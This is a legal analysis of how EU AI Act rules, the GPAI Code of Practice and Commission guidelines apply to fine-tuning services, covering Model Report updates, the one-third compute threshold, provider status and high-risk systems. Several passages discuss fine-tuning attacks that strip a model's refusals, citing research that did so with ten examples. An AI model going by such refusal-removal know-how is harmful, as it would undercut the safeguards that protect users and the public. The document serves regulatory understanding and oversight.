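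Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or ordinarily delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The measure doesn't require signatories to let evaluators use the fine-tuning service. But the version with the fewest mitigations may behave much like a model whose refusals a customer has trained away, so tests on it could show the public what an attacker would gain.

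### Does opening a tuning service require a new Model Report?

The vendor in the earlier example put a closed model with systemic risk on the EU market in March 2026 and opens it to fine-tuning in December. If the vendor has signed the Code, Measure 7.6 requires it to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The measure's examples include material changes in the model's use, capabilities, propensities or affordances.

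An affordance, which the glossary does not define, is roughly something the model's setting makes possible, such as internet access. Appendix 1.3.3 includes access to tools, release and distribution strategies, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" under the heading "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". Opening a tuning service changes how the vendor distributes the model and probably makes its guardrails easier to remove.

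The test is whether the earlier justification still holds. If the March report assumed that nobody outside the company could train the model, its justification no longer holds. If the report already considered tuning by customers and tested the safeguards against it, opening the service may change nothing. The vendor might object that distribution belongs with the "other" sources and is not an affordance. This is possible, since the appendix doesn't sort its entries, but it shouldn't matter much because the examples only illustrate the test.

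The deadline for the update is less certain. When a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, the signatory must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before making the change available on the market. Otherwise it has a reasonable amount of time. The vendor in the example retrained its model to prepare it for tuning, so it should finish the update before it opens the service. A vendor that opened the same service without changing the weights could argue that it had changed only access to the model, and so had a reasonable amount of time.

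That argument is consistent with the wording but conflicts with the purpose. The recitals call for interpreting the whole chapter in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and an assessment done after customers have started fine-tuning does little to serve that aim. Measure 1.2 also lists changes in user access and affordances as possible triggers for lighter evaluations, so the vendor may have to run some tests even if the argument is accepted.

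A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged or another exception applies. A vendor that concluded in December that it had no reason to update might still have to describe the tuning service a few months later.

The glossary says that one model may have many versions, "such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes", but does not specify who does the fine-tuning. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the versions on the market or in use, including differences in their mitigations. Read literally, the two together could require a vendor to describe thousands of models that its customers have fine-tuned.

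But the glossary also limits "model" to the versions relevant in context. In risk assessment, these are generally the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no mitigations, and those in wide use. A firm's contract-drafting model would rarely matter on its own, but a customised version with millions of users might, as might one that no longer refused harmful requests. It makes sense to describe customers' models as a group and single out any that are unusually risky or popular.

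| Event | Is an update necessary? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor opens tuning that its Model Report did not consider | Probably | Before opening, on the better reading |
| The vendor opens tuning that its Model Report already assessed | Not for that reason alone | At the next six-monthly update, if one is due |
| A researcher shows how to get past the data screen | Yes, if the risk is acceptable only because of the screen | Within a reasonable time |
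| A firm tunes the model on its own contracts | No | Not applicable |

### Risks and models outside the chapter

All of this concerns systemic risks. Every signatory with a covered model must assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

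Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists possibilities such as discrimination, hateful content and child sexual abuse material, but these count only if they meet the Act's demanding definition of systemic risk.

The safeguards that companies describe for their tuning services mostly address harms outside the four risks, like hateful or sexual content, though a few of OpenAI's test categories, such as propaganda and advice on illicit acts, come near them. A vendor could reasonably leave much of this information out of its Model Report. But a report might show that the vendor has no tuning safeguard aimed at biological weapons, which would be more useful to the AI Office than knowing how the vendor filters insults.

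The chapter also applies only to models with systemic risk, and a vendor doesn't have to offer fine-tuning on its most capable model. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to consider updating it. If the Commission raised the threshold, some vendors might no longer have to report on their tuning safeguards.

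Even for covered models, the Code relaxes several requirements if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have had a full risk assessment and a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

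The new model must then create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and have no known difference that would foreseeably materially increase risk. If it meets these conditions for the relevant risks, the signatory can skip independent outside evaluations, free access for researchers, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of the Model Report. The signatory must still write the Model Report and explain in it why the model qualifies.

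A vendor could lose this relief by selling fine-tuning. Its new model might score the same on benchmarks as an older one that customers could not fine-tune, but the benchmarks measure the model before anyone has tuned it. The official text also includes affordances and safety mitigations among the characteristics to compare, so the vendor has to consider whether fine-tuning makes the new model riskier.

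*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the vice-chairs, omits "affordances" from this condition. A vendor working from that copy could miss the strongest reason a tuning service matters here. The site refers readers to the official PDFs, which the European Commission links from its page on the Code. Only the English version of the Code is official, and the Future of Life Institute warns that the translations on its own site are AI-generated.

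### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models except those under the open-source exemption. Providers can fill in its *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each field as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (businesses that build the model into their own AI systems). The form has no field for a fine-tuning service or its safeguards.

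It mentions fine-tuning under "model dependencies". If the provider made its model by modifying or fine-tuning another general-purpose model already on the market, it must name the original model. All three groups receive this information, but it covers the model's origin, not what customers may do with the model afterwards.

Two other fields come close to covering fine-tuning safeguards. Under "distribution channels", the provider lists how people can get the model and, for regulators, the level of access, such as weights-level or black-box. Black-box access means that users can only send requests and read the answers. Fine-tuning through an API falls between the two, because the customer changes the weights without seeing them. A careful provider would mention it, but the field does not require the provider to explain how it controls that access.

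The field on unsuitable data sources has a recommended length of 400 words, but it concerns the provider's own data and goes only to regulators, as does the matching entry in Annex XI.

Measure 1.2 gives business customers a better way to get information than the form. A downstream provider can request any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system, or to comply with the Act. The signatory must normally answer within 14 days, though it may still protect trade secrets. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" making their documentation public, according to AGORA's copy of the measure.

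A business that plans to build a tool on a fine-tuned model could ask the vendor whether fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and whether the vendor tests for this. The vendor would find it hard to avoid answering entirely, though it could probably withhold exact thresholds. Customers can ask whether or not the model has systemic risk, so this option is more useful to many of them than anything in the Safety and Security chapter, but it only helps those who know to ask.

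### Who has signed

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include the main American companies that sell fine-tuning, but several developers whose models customers might want to fine-tune are not on the list.

| Position | Companies | Does the Safety and Security chapter apply to their models with systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; also Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias | Yes |
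| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | Yes |
| Publicly refused | Meta | No |
| Not on the list | Alibaba and Together AI, among others | No |

xAI signed only one chapter of the Code, but that chapter contains both of the Code's references to fine-tuning attacks, so its partial signature covers nearly as much on this subject as a full one would. xAI has not committed to the Model Documentation Form or to answering business customers within 14 days.

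Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission disagrees about the Code's scope. On fine-tuning, Meta's objection has some basis, since the Act never mentions testing against fine-tuning attacks. But Article 55 does require state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing, and it is hard to see how a provider could meet that standard for an open or tunable model without trying to remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

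The European Commission named 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight of them were no longer on its list and one company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight, which include Accexible and Lawise, is a large tuning vendor. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce considered how information about the real-world use of models could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The summary doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the taskforce would be an obvious place to settle whether opening a fine-tuning service requires a new Model Report. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years.

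### What a company outside the Code must show

The European Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to tell the AI Office what measures they have implemented and to explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act. It suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code.

A non-signatory that uses this method for a model with systemic risk still has to address Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3. It could describe its own tests against fine-tuning attacks or argue that another approach reduces the risk equally well. Because it has not committed to the Code's format, the AI Office might not receive random samples of test outputs, for example, unless the Office asked for them.

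The AI Office would probably ask for more information from companies that don't sign the Code than from those that do. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the Office will know less about how they comply. It also expects the Office to need more detail from them about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle. A vendor that declined to sign and then opened a fine-tuning service could therefore have to explain its safeguards in response to a formal request, without the Code as a guide.

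## When does fine-tuning a model make someone its provider under EU law?

Someone who fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the tuning changes the model significantly. The European Commission's main indicator of a significant change is whether the tuning takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. An ordinary tuning job takes hundreds of thousands of times less compute than that threshold, so tuning customers almost never have to produce the documentation and public summary required of providers.

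A separate rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It has no compute threshold, so even a small amount of fine-tuning could make a firm the system's provider. The provider's duties do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What counts as a significant change

The AI Act deals with modified general-purpose models only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law but are not binding on their own. According to recital 97, models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not settle who is then responsible for compliance. The Commission gave its own answer in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines.

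Those paragraphs concern downstream modifiers, actors other than the original provider who do not act on its behalf. When a contractor tunes a model for the model's developer, the work counts as the developer's, and the contractor is not a downstream modifier. The paragraphs apply whether or not a modifier also builds the model into an AI system.

Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. Starting from this rule, the Commission concludes that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change.

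The word "indicative" leaves some room for exceptions. The Commission also calls its 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models indicative, and expressly allows exceptions to it in both directions. Paragraphs 60 to 71 contain no such exceptions, but the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment throughout. A modification well below the one-third threshold could therefore still be significant in principle.

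However, the European Commission says in its general FAQ on the guidelines that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A company that read only the FAQ would think this threshold was the whole rule rather than an indicator, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine that company.

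A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider only if it also places the model on the EU market under its own name. Internal use counts as placing it on the market if it affects people's rights in the EU or is essential to a service for others. A bank that retrained a model heavily enough to cross the threshold, and used it to assess loan applications, could not avoid provider status by keeping the model in-house.

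The modified model must also still be general-purpose for the modifier to count as its provider. In their academic analysis *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg point out that a modifier can avoid a provider's duties by turning the model into a narrow one. It would be hard to show that a typical fine-tuned language model has become narrow, since a model that drafts contracts in a house style can usually still write code or answer questions about history.

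The Commission's consultation draft also applied the one-third test to the original provider's changes to its own model, but the final guidelines apply it only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. A vendor can therefore retrain its own model with any amount of compute, and it remains the same model under the Act.

### How far an ordinary tuning job falls short

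A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model on the text and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The firm tunes it on 10 million tokens of contracts, passing over them once:

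- The tuning takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.
- The original training took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- One-third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 500,000 times what the firm used.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. For full fine-tuning, the rule therefore comes down to one-third of the original number of tokens, which is 5 trillion here. Repeated passes over the same file count each time:

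| Tokens processed in tuning the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (for instance, ten short examples over several passes) | 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 500 million times |
| 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 500,000 times |
| 30 million (the same file, three passes) | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | About 170,000 times |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 times |
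| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | At the threshold |

A firm that used LoRA would fall slightly further short, because it would skip the calculations for updating the frozen original weights.

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For models with systemic risk, it also counts other compute, including the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a modifier of such a model generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The total for reinforcement fine-tuning may therefore be much larger than the size of the customer's training file suggests, because the model produces many answers and the training rewards the better ones.

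Evaluations and red teaming do not count toward the threshold in either case, no matter how often a vendor runs them on a tuned model.

Companies that do very heavy post-training, the training that follows the large initial run, are more likely to exceed the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, which would be two-thirds as much as the initial training. A company that used proportionally as much compute on someone else's base model would be well over the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

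Paragraphs 60 to 71 leave open whether several rounds of tuning count together. This hardly matters for the firm with the contracts, which would need half a million such jobs to reach the threshold. But if each round counted separately, a large developer could stay below the threshold by splitting one long training run into parts, so it makes sense to add up successive rounds on the same model.

### If the original compute is unknown

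If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses one-third of the compute that normally puts a model in the original's legal class. That is one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

| Original model | Its compute | One-third of that | Threshold if the compute is unknown |
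|---|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion-parameter model above | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The vendor's closed model in the earlier example | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The fallback threshold is almost always stricter than one based on the model's actual training compute, because most models took more compute than the minimum for their class. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. A company planning heavy training therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original model took. The firm with 10 million tokens would be about 8,000 times below even the fallback threshold.

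The documentation that business customers receive under Annex XII includes the model's size but not its training compute. A customer could estimate the compute by multiplying the size by the amount of data given in the public training summary, but this may be too rough, since the guidelines expect estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers, which makes the calculation easier.

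### Who modifies a model tuned through an API?

If the firm in the example downloads the weights and trains them on its own machines, it is clearly the one modifying the model. The modifier is harder to identify when a customer uploads a file to a closed-model vendor, whose machines then change weights that the customer never sees. Under footnote 12 of the guidelines, the Commission would decide case by case who is modifying the model, and an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights", for example in fine-tuning through an API.

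Control of the weights favours treating the vendor as the modifier, because the vendor stores them, runs the training code and can refuse to deploy the result. But the footnote treats this control as a possible factor rather than a test.

Other factors point to the customer as the provider. In its 2026 FAQ on the AI Act, the European Commission notes that whoever trains a model may not be in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically. The test is under whose authority the training takes place, and contracts, among other things, can help to show this. In most tuning services, the customer chooses the data and the base model, starts the job, pays for it and uses the result.

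The consequences are quite different for the vendor, but not for the customer:

| | If the vendor is the modifier | If the customer is the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the one-third test apply? | No, because the tuning is part of the vendor's own development | Yes |
| Who is the provider of the tuned model? | The vendor, however much compute the job takes | The customer above one-third; below it, the tuning creates no new provider |
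| Is the customer's file part of the data the vendor must document? | Yes | No |
| Does the vendor have to describe its data screen to regulators? | Probably, under the Annex XI entry on data curation | Only if another entry covers it |
| What does the customer owe as a model provider? | Nothing | Nothing, unless it crosses the threshold |

Footnote 12 could therefore determine whether a vendor's file checks belong in its technical documentation. If customers' files count as the vendor's own training data, checks that reject some of those files are part of the filtering that Annex XI requires the vendor to explain.

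Treating the vendor as the modifier would require it to update its documents after every customer's fine-tuning job. Describing customised versions as a group would reduce this burden, but the guidelines contain no provision allowing it.

Who counts as the provider also affects the compliance deadline. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the FAQ confirms that this can cover later releases of the same model. A vendor that counts as the modifier could therefore use the extra time for new tuned versions of an old model, but a customer whose heavy training created a new model in 2026 could not.

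Until the Commission or a court settles the question, vendors and customers can state in their contracts who directs the training. Such a clause would be evidence, but it would not bind the Commission. Either way, the vendor of a model with systemic risk must assess what customers might do with its tuning service.

### What a modifier that crosses the line owes

Recital 109 limits the duties of someone who modifies a general-purpose model to "that modification or fine-tuning". The European Commission applies this limit to each of the four duties in Article 53, but not to the duty to appoint a representative:

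| Duty | What the modifier has to cover |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | The modification, including new sources of training data |
| Documentation for business customers | The modification |
| Copyright policy | The data used in the modification |
| Public training summary | The data used in the modification |
| Authorised representative in the EU | The full duty, if the modifier is based outside the EU |

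If the modifier releases its model under a qualifying open-source licence and the model has no systemic risk, its only remaining obligations as a provider are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Recital 109 gives the example of adding information to the existing technical documentation. A modifier will rarely have that documentation, since the original provider has to give it only to regulators. In practice the modifier would write a separate supplement, and the AI Office would have to read the two together.

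The supplement could cover fine-tuning safeguards more clearly than an ordinary vendor's documentation does. The modifier is now the provider, so the tuning data is clearly its own training data, and it must explain how it filtered that data and checked for unsuitable sources. The supplement should also include the modifier's evaluation results. If regulators asked, a company that trained an open-weight model on 6 trillion more tokens would have to tell them how it kept harmful material out.

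If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and comply with the extra duties in Article 55.

The guidelines do not explain how recital 109's limit would apply to these duties. The recital's wording is broad enough to include them, but it is hard to see how a company could evaluate only its modification. Whether a tuned model can help someone make a weapon depends on both its original training and the modification, so the modifier should expect to evaluate the whole model.

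A modifier can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 3 × 10^24. The company becomes a provider because it added more than one-third of the original compute, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk because the total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the company adds only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total still exceeds 10^25, but the addition is below the one-third threshold. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would have made such a company a provider, to stop developers from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting the work. The final section on modifiers does not include that rule. The Commission could still argue that the extra training significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but its own one-third indicator would not support that argument.

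### Small tuning runs that remove safeguards

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. A run of that size on the 70-billion-parameter model might use 500 million times less compute than the threshold. The compute test therefore misses the kind of change that fine-tuning safeguards are meant to prevent.

The European Commission uses compute anyway because it wants a test that companies can apply easily, and because it expects a modification that uses this much compute to change a model enough to interest regulators and business customers. Such a modification will also have used a lot of data, which is relevant to copyright and the public summary. These are fair reasons for applying a compute test to most of the obligations in Article 53. A customer who adds ten examples has little to put in a summary of training content, so requiring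 one would serve little purpose.

The Commission makes the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that it treats models of different sizes equally. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so larger models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. The relative threshold is a good measure of how much training a modifier has added, but a poor measure of whether fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. The longer the original developer trained the model, the smaller the share of the original training compute needed to fine-tune it on the same ten examples.

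The Commission's reasoning on systemic risk is more relevant to safeguards. It considers that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk, so the modifier must take over the assessment. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That seems right for the removal of refusals, because researchers have known about it for years and the Code of Practice mentions fine-tuning attacks twice. The original provider is also better placed than most customers to test for it.

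But this argument works only for models with systemic risk, because only their providers have to assess risks. If someone removes a smaller model's refusals with a short fine-tuning run, the original provider doesn't have to assess that risk, and the person who fine-tuned the model does not become a provider.

Even for the most capable models, a developer can foresee the general danger without knowing about a particular case. The developer of an open-weight model can test how easily its refusals can be removed, but not a version that someone else later tunes and puts into a product. The Commission could treat that company or individual as a provider by finding a significant change in systemic risk, but they would have had little warning from the guidelines.

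### Adding a test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would systematically assess what could go wrong because of the change, using an engineering method for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan indicated major risks, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used.

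Their approach differs from the Commission's mainly for small but dangerous changes:

| Modification | Result under the Commission's indicator | Result under Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Light tuning on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider | Generally not a provider |
| Light tuning on hate speech or strongly biased data | Not a provider | Provider, if the scan shows major risks |
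| Changing the weights to disable refusals | Not a provider, unless it takes more than one-third | Provider, if the scan shows a major increase in risk |
| Reinforcement learning that reshapes the model's behaviour | Provider above one-third | Usually a provider, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
| Letting the model look up company documents, without training | Not a provider | Generally not a provider, except for catastrophic risks |

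They would also impose the duties in Articles 53 and 54 for a significant increase in any risk relevant under the Act, but those in Article 55 only for a change in systemic risk.

The legal basis for treating fine-tuners as providers is an analogy with Article 25, which makes some modifiers of high-risk systems into providers, read together with recital 109. Hacker and Holweg support this with the example of an organisation that tunes a powerful model on hateful forum posts. They argue that if only original providers had duties, nobody would have to evaluate the resulting chatbot. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the original provider of a model with systemic risk must consider foreseeable misuse. But that provider would not have to test this particular chatbot, and much hateful content does not amount to a systemic risk.

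The analogy to Article 25 is less certain, because Parliament and the member states limited that article to high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that this suggests lawmakers meant to put the duties for general-purpose models mainly on the original providers. They also accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Consequence scanning can also fail in practice, because someone who removes refusals on purpose will not scan honestly, and an honest firm may not see the danger in its data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless datasets weakens safety to some extent, so a firm that treated well-curated industrial data as safe in its scan could miss the problem. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by recommending that customers test the tuned model in the setting where they plan to use it. Those tests would probably reveal more about lost refusals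 than the scan would.

In their view, anyone who becomes a provider through a substantial modification would also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive lets injured people seek disclosure of evidence, so a court case might reveal a modifier's tests or data checks. However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, and the disclosure would come after the harm.

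### The Commission's position in 2026

The Commission has so far kept the one-third rule. Its FAQ, as it stood on 28 April 2026, repeats the test of significant change, the one-third indicator and both fallbacks almost word for word. It adds no consequence test and no exception for tuning that removes safeguards. The Commission repeats that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve, and promises to review the guidelines regularly.

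The Commission may also reconsider its more lenient treatment of vendors. According to the FAQ, the Commission counts all of a provider's own versions as one model only "for now", for the sake of legal certainty.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of the FAQ, describes obligations as depending on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. In the FAQ's answer on modified models, however, they depend on compute. The mention of control may come from the separate answer about who is in charge of training, which matters more for tuning through an API.

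The European Commission also published no revised edition of the guidelines in the spring. On 1 May 2026, the page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Some later commentary dates the guidelines to 2026, which could make readers think the Commission had replaced them.

### Tuning a high-risk system

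The AI Act has firmer rules for AI systems, meaning models combined with an interface and other components that people can use. Article 25(1) makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
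- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is how a provider shows that its system meets those requirements. The definition does not depend on how much compute the modification uses. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that responsibility can shift when someone modifies a high-risk system or significantly changes a general-purpose model, and that the two cases need separate assessments.

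Suppose a staffing agency buys software that ranks CVs and has the software's model tuned on the agency's hiring records. The tuning might take less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model, which is too little to make the agency the model's provider. But if the records reflect past discrimination, the tuning could affect the system's accuracy or introduce bias, and the agency could become the provider of the whole CV-ranking system.

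Whether a customer who fine-tunes high-risk software becomes its provider depends partly on what the software company planned for. If the company's conformity assessment covered fine-tuning by customers, with limits on the data and tests of the result, a customer who stayed within those limits would not have made a substantial modification. A company that wants to sell high-risk software that customers can fine-tune therefore has a strong reason to document its fine-tuning safeguards, even though no provision requires a section on them.

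An agency that became the provider would need a new conformity assessment. It would have to meet requirements on data governance, accuracy, robustness and security, draw up documentation, register the system in an EU database and give instructions to the businesses that use it. Its checks on the tuning data would fit under data governance, so these requirements are a more direct route to disclosure than the rules for general-purpose models. The original supplier would have to cooperate and provide the information the agency needed, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

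Under Article 25(1), a firm can become a provider by changing a system's purpose, even if it does no tuning. Hacker and Holweg argue, for example, that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT to screen a few candidates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that such questions are especially difficult for general-purpose systems, because their intended purpose is harder to identify.

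The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 puts more of this responsibility on the original provider. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose. A customer who then used the system for recruitment would not be changing its purpose, because it was already high-risk.

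A company that builds its own CV-ranking tool on a tuned model has developed an AI system, so it is that system's provider under the ordinary definition. This holds even if Article 25(1) does not apply and the company is not the provider of the underlying model.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
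|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, biometrics and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Mayer Brown, these duties generally do not apply to systems already in service before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In August 2026, one answer in the Commission's FAQ still listed the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Under the new dates, a CV-ranking tool that a private company puts into service in early 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, until someone retunes it in a way that significantly changes its design.

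## Do EU disclosure duties reach companies that host fine-tuning of other companies' models?

EU disclosure duties mostly do not reach companies that host fine-tuning of other companies' models. A host is normally neither the provider nor the distributor of the models it tunes for customers, so the AI Act does not require it to provide technical documentation, a public summary or a Model Report. From December 2027, it will need a written agreement with customers who build high-risk systems on what information it gives them, but the two companies can keep that information private.

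The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, can plausibly be read as already requiring a host to describe publicly how it screens customers' training files. This reading is an inference from the DSA's wording. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models cover only the AI Act and do not address it.

### Why a host is not usually the provider

Under the AI Act, a provider must have developed a model or had it developed, and a host that adds Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to its catalogue has done neither. The host probably hasn't placed the model on the market either, because that term covers only the first time anyone makes the model available in the EU (see Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act).

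In one example in paragraph 51 of the guidelines, a company develops a model and uploads it to another company's online repository, and the developer is the provider. This plainly covers a site like Hugging Face. It fits a tuning host less well, because the host changes the model's weights, while a repository only stores the model.

Another example in the same paragraph is closer to hosted fine-tuning: if company A has company B develop a model on its behalf, and A places that model on the market, A is the provider. A customer that orders a training run from a host is in much the same position as A. So even if the run were large enough to create a new model, the customer would arguably be the provider and the host its contractor. This is an inference, because the example does not mention fine-tuning.

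Paragraph 53 gives examples of when a model is placed on the market, not of who is responsible for it. They include making the model available through an API or a cloud computing service and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Hosts do these things every day, so the list could suggest that they are providers, but the relevant examples all involve making the model available "for the first time". If a developer launches its model in the EU through a host's cloud service, paragraph 57 points to the developer as the provider.

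The Commission may treat whoever controls the weights as the one modifying the model, and that would often be the host. This matters much less for a host than for a closed-model vendor, because the host isn't the original provider and the one-third compute test applies to it as it does to a customer. An ordinary tuning job uses far less compute than that test requires.

A host with many customers could conceivably run 500,000 jobs, the number that the firm with the contracts would have needed to reach the compute threshold. The guidelines don't discuss whether to add up unrelated customers' jobs, but doing so would make little sense, because each job produces a separate model that has changed little from the original.

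The Code of Practice helps providers meet their duties, so in practice it does not apply to a company that acts only as a host. Together AI's absence from the list of signatories is therefore weak evidence about its safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft have signed, but their commitments cover models for which they are the provider, not the open-weight models they tune for customers.

The AI Office can still learn about a host's safeguards from the model's developer. If OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data screen to limit the systemic risk of a model that Microsoft tunes, OpenAI would have to explain that in its Model Report. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a host's screen, so it has little reason to mention one.

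### When a host could become a provider

Suppose a host lightly tunes an open-weight model on legal texts and sells the result under its own brand. The brand alone doesn't make the host the provider, because a provider must also have developed a model, and under the Commission's approach light tuning doesn't count as developing a new one. The original developer remains the provider, so a buyer who sees only the host's brand may not know whose training summary to look for.

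Under the stricter rule for high-risk systems, a company that puts its name on an existing system becomes that system's provider. The guidelines contain no example of a rebranded model, and a court could give the name more weight. The position is clearer if the host pays an outside laboratory to develop a new model and then launches it under the host's name, because the host is then the provider.

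A host can also cross the one-third threshold by heavily training a model itself, perhaps to give customers a better starting point for their own tuning. It would then have to produce the documents required of a modifier. Releasing the new model under a qualifying open-source licence would exempt it from most of them, but the European Commission treats a model as monetised, and so not exempt, if its provider hosts it exclusively on a platform where users pay for access. A host that offered its improved model only in its own paid catalogue would therefore have to produce all the documents for the modification.

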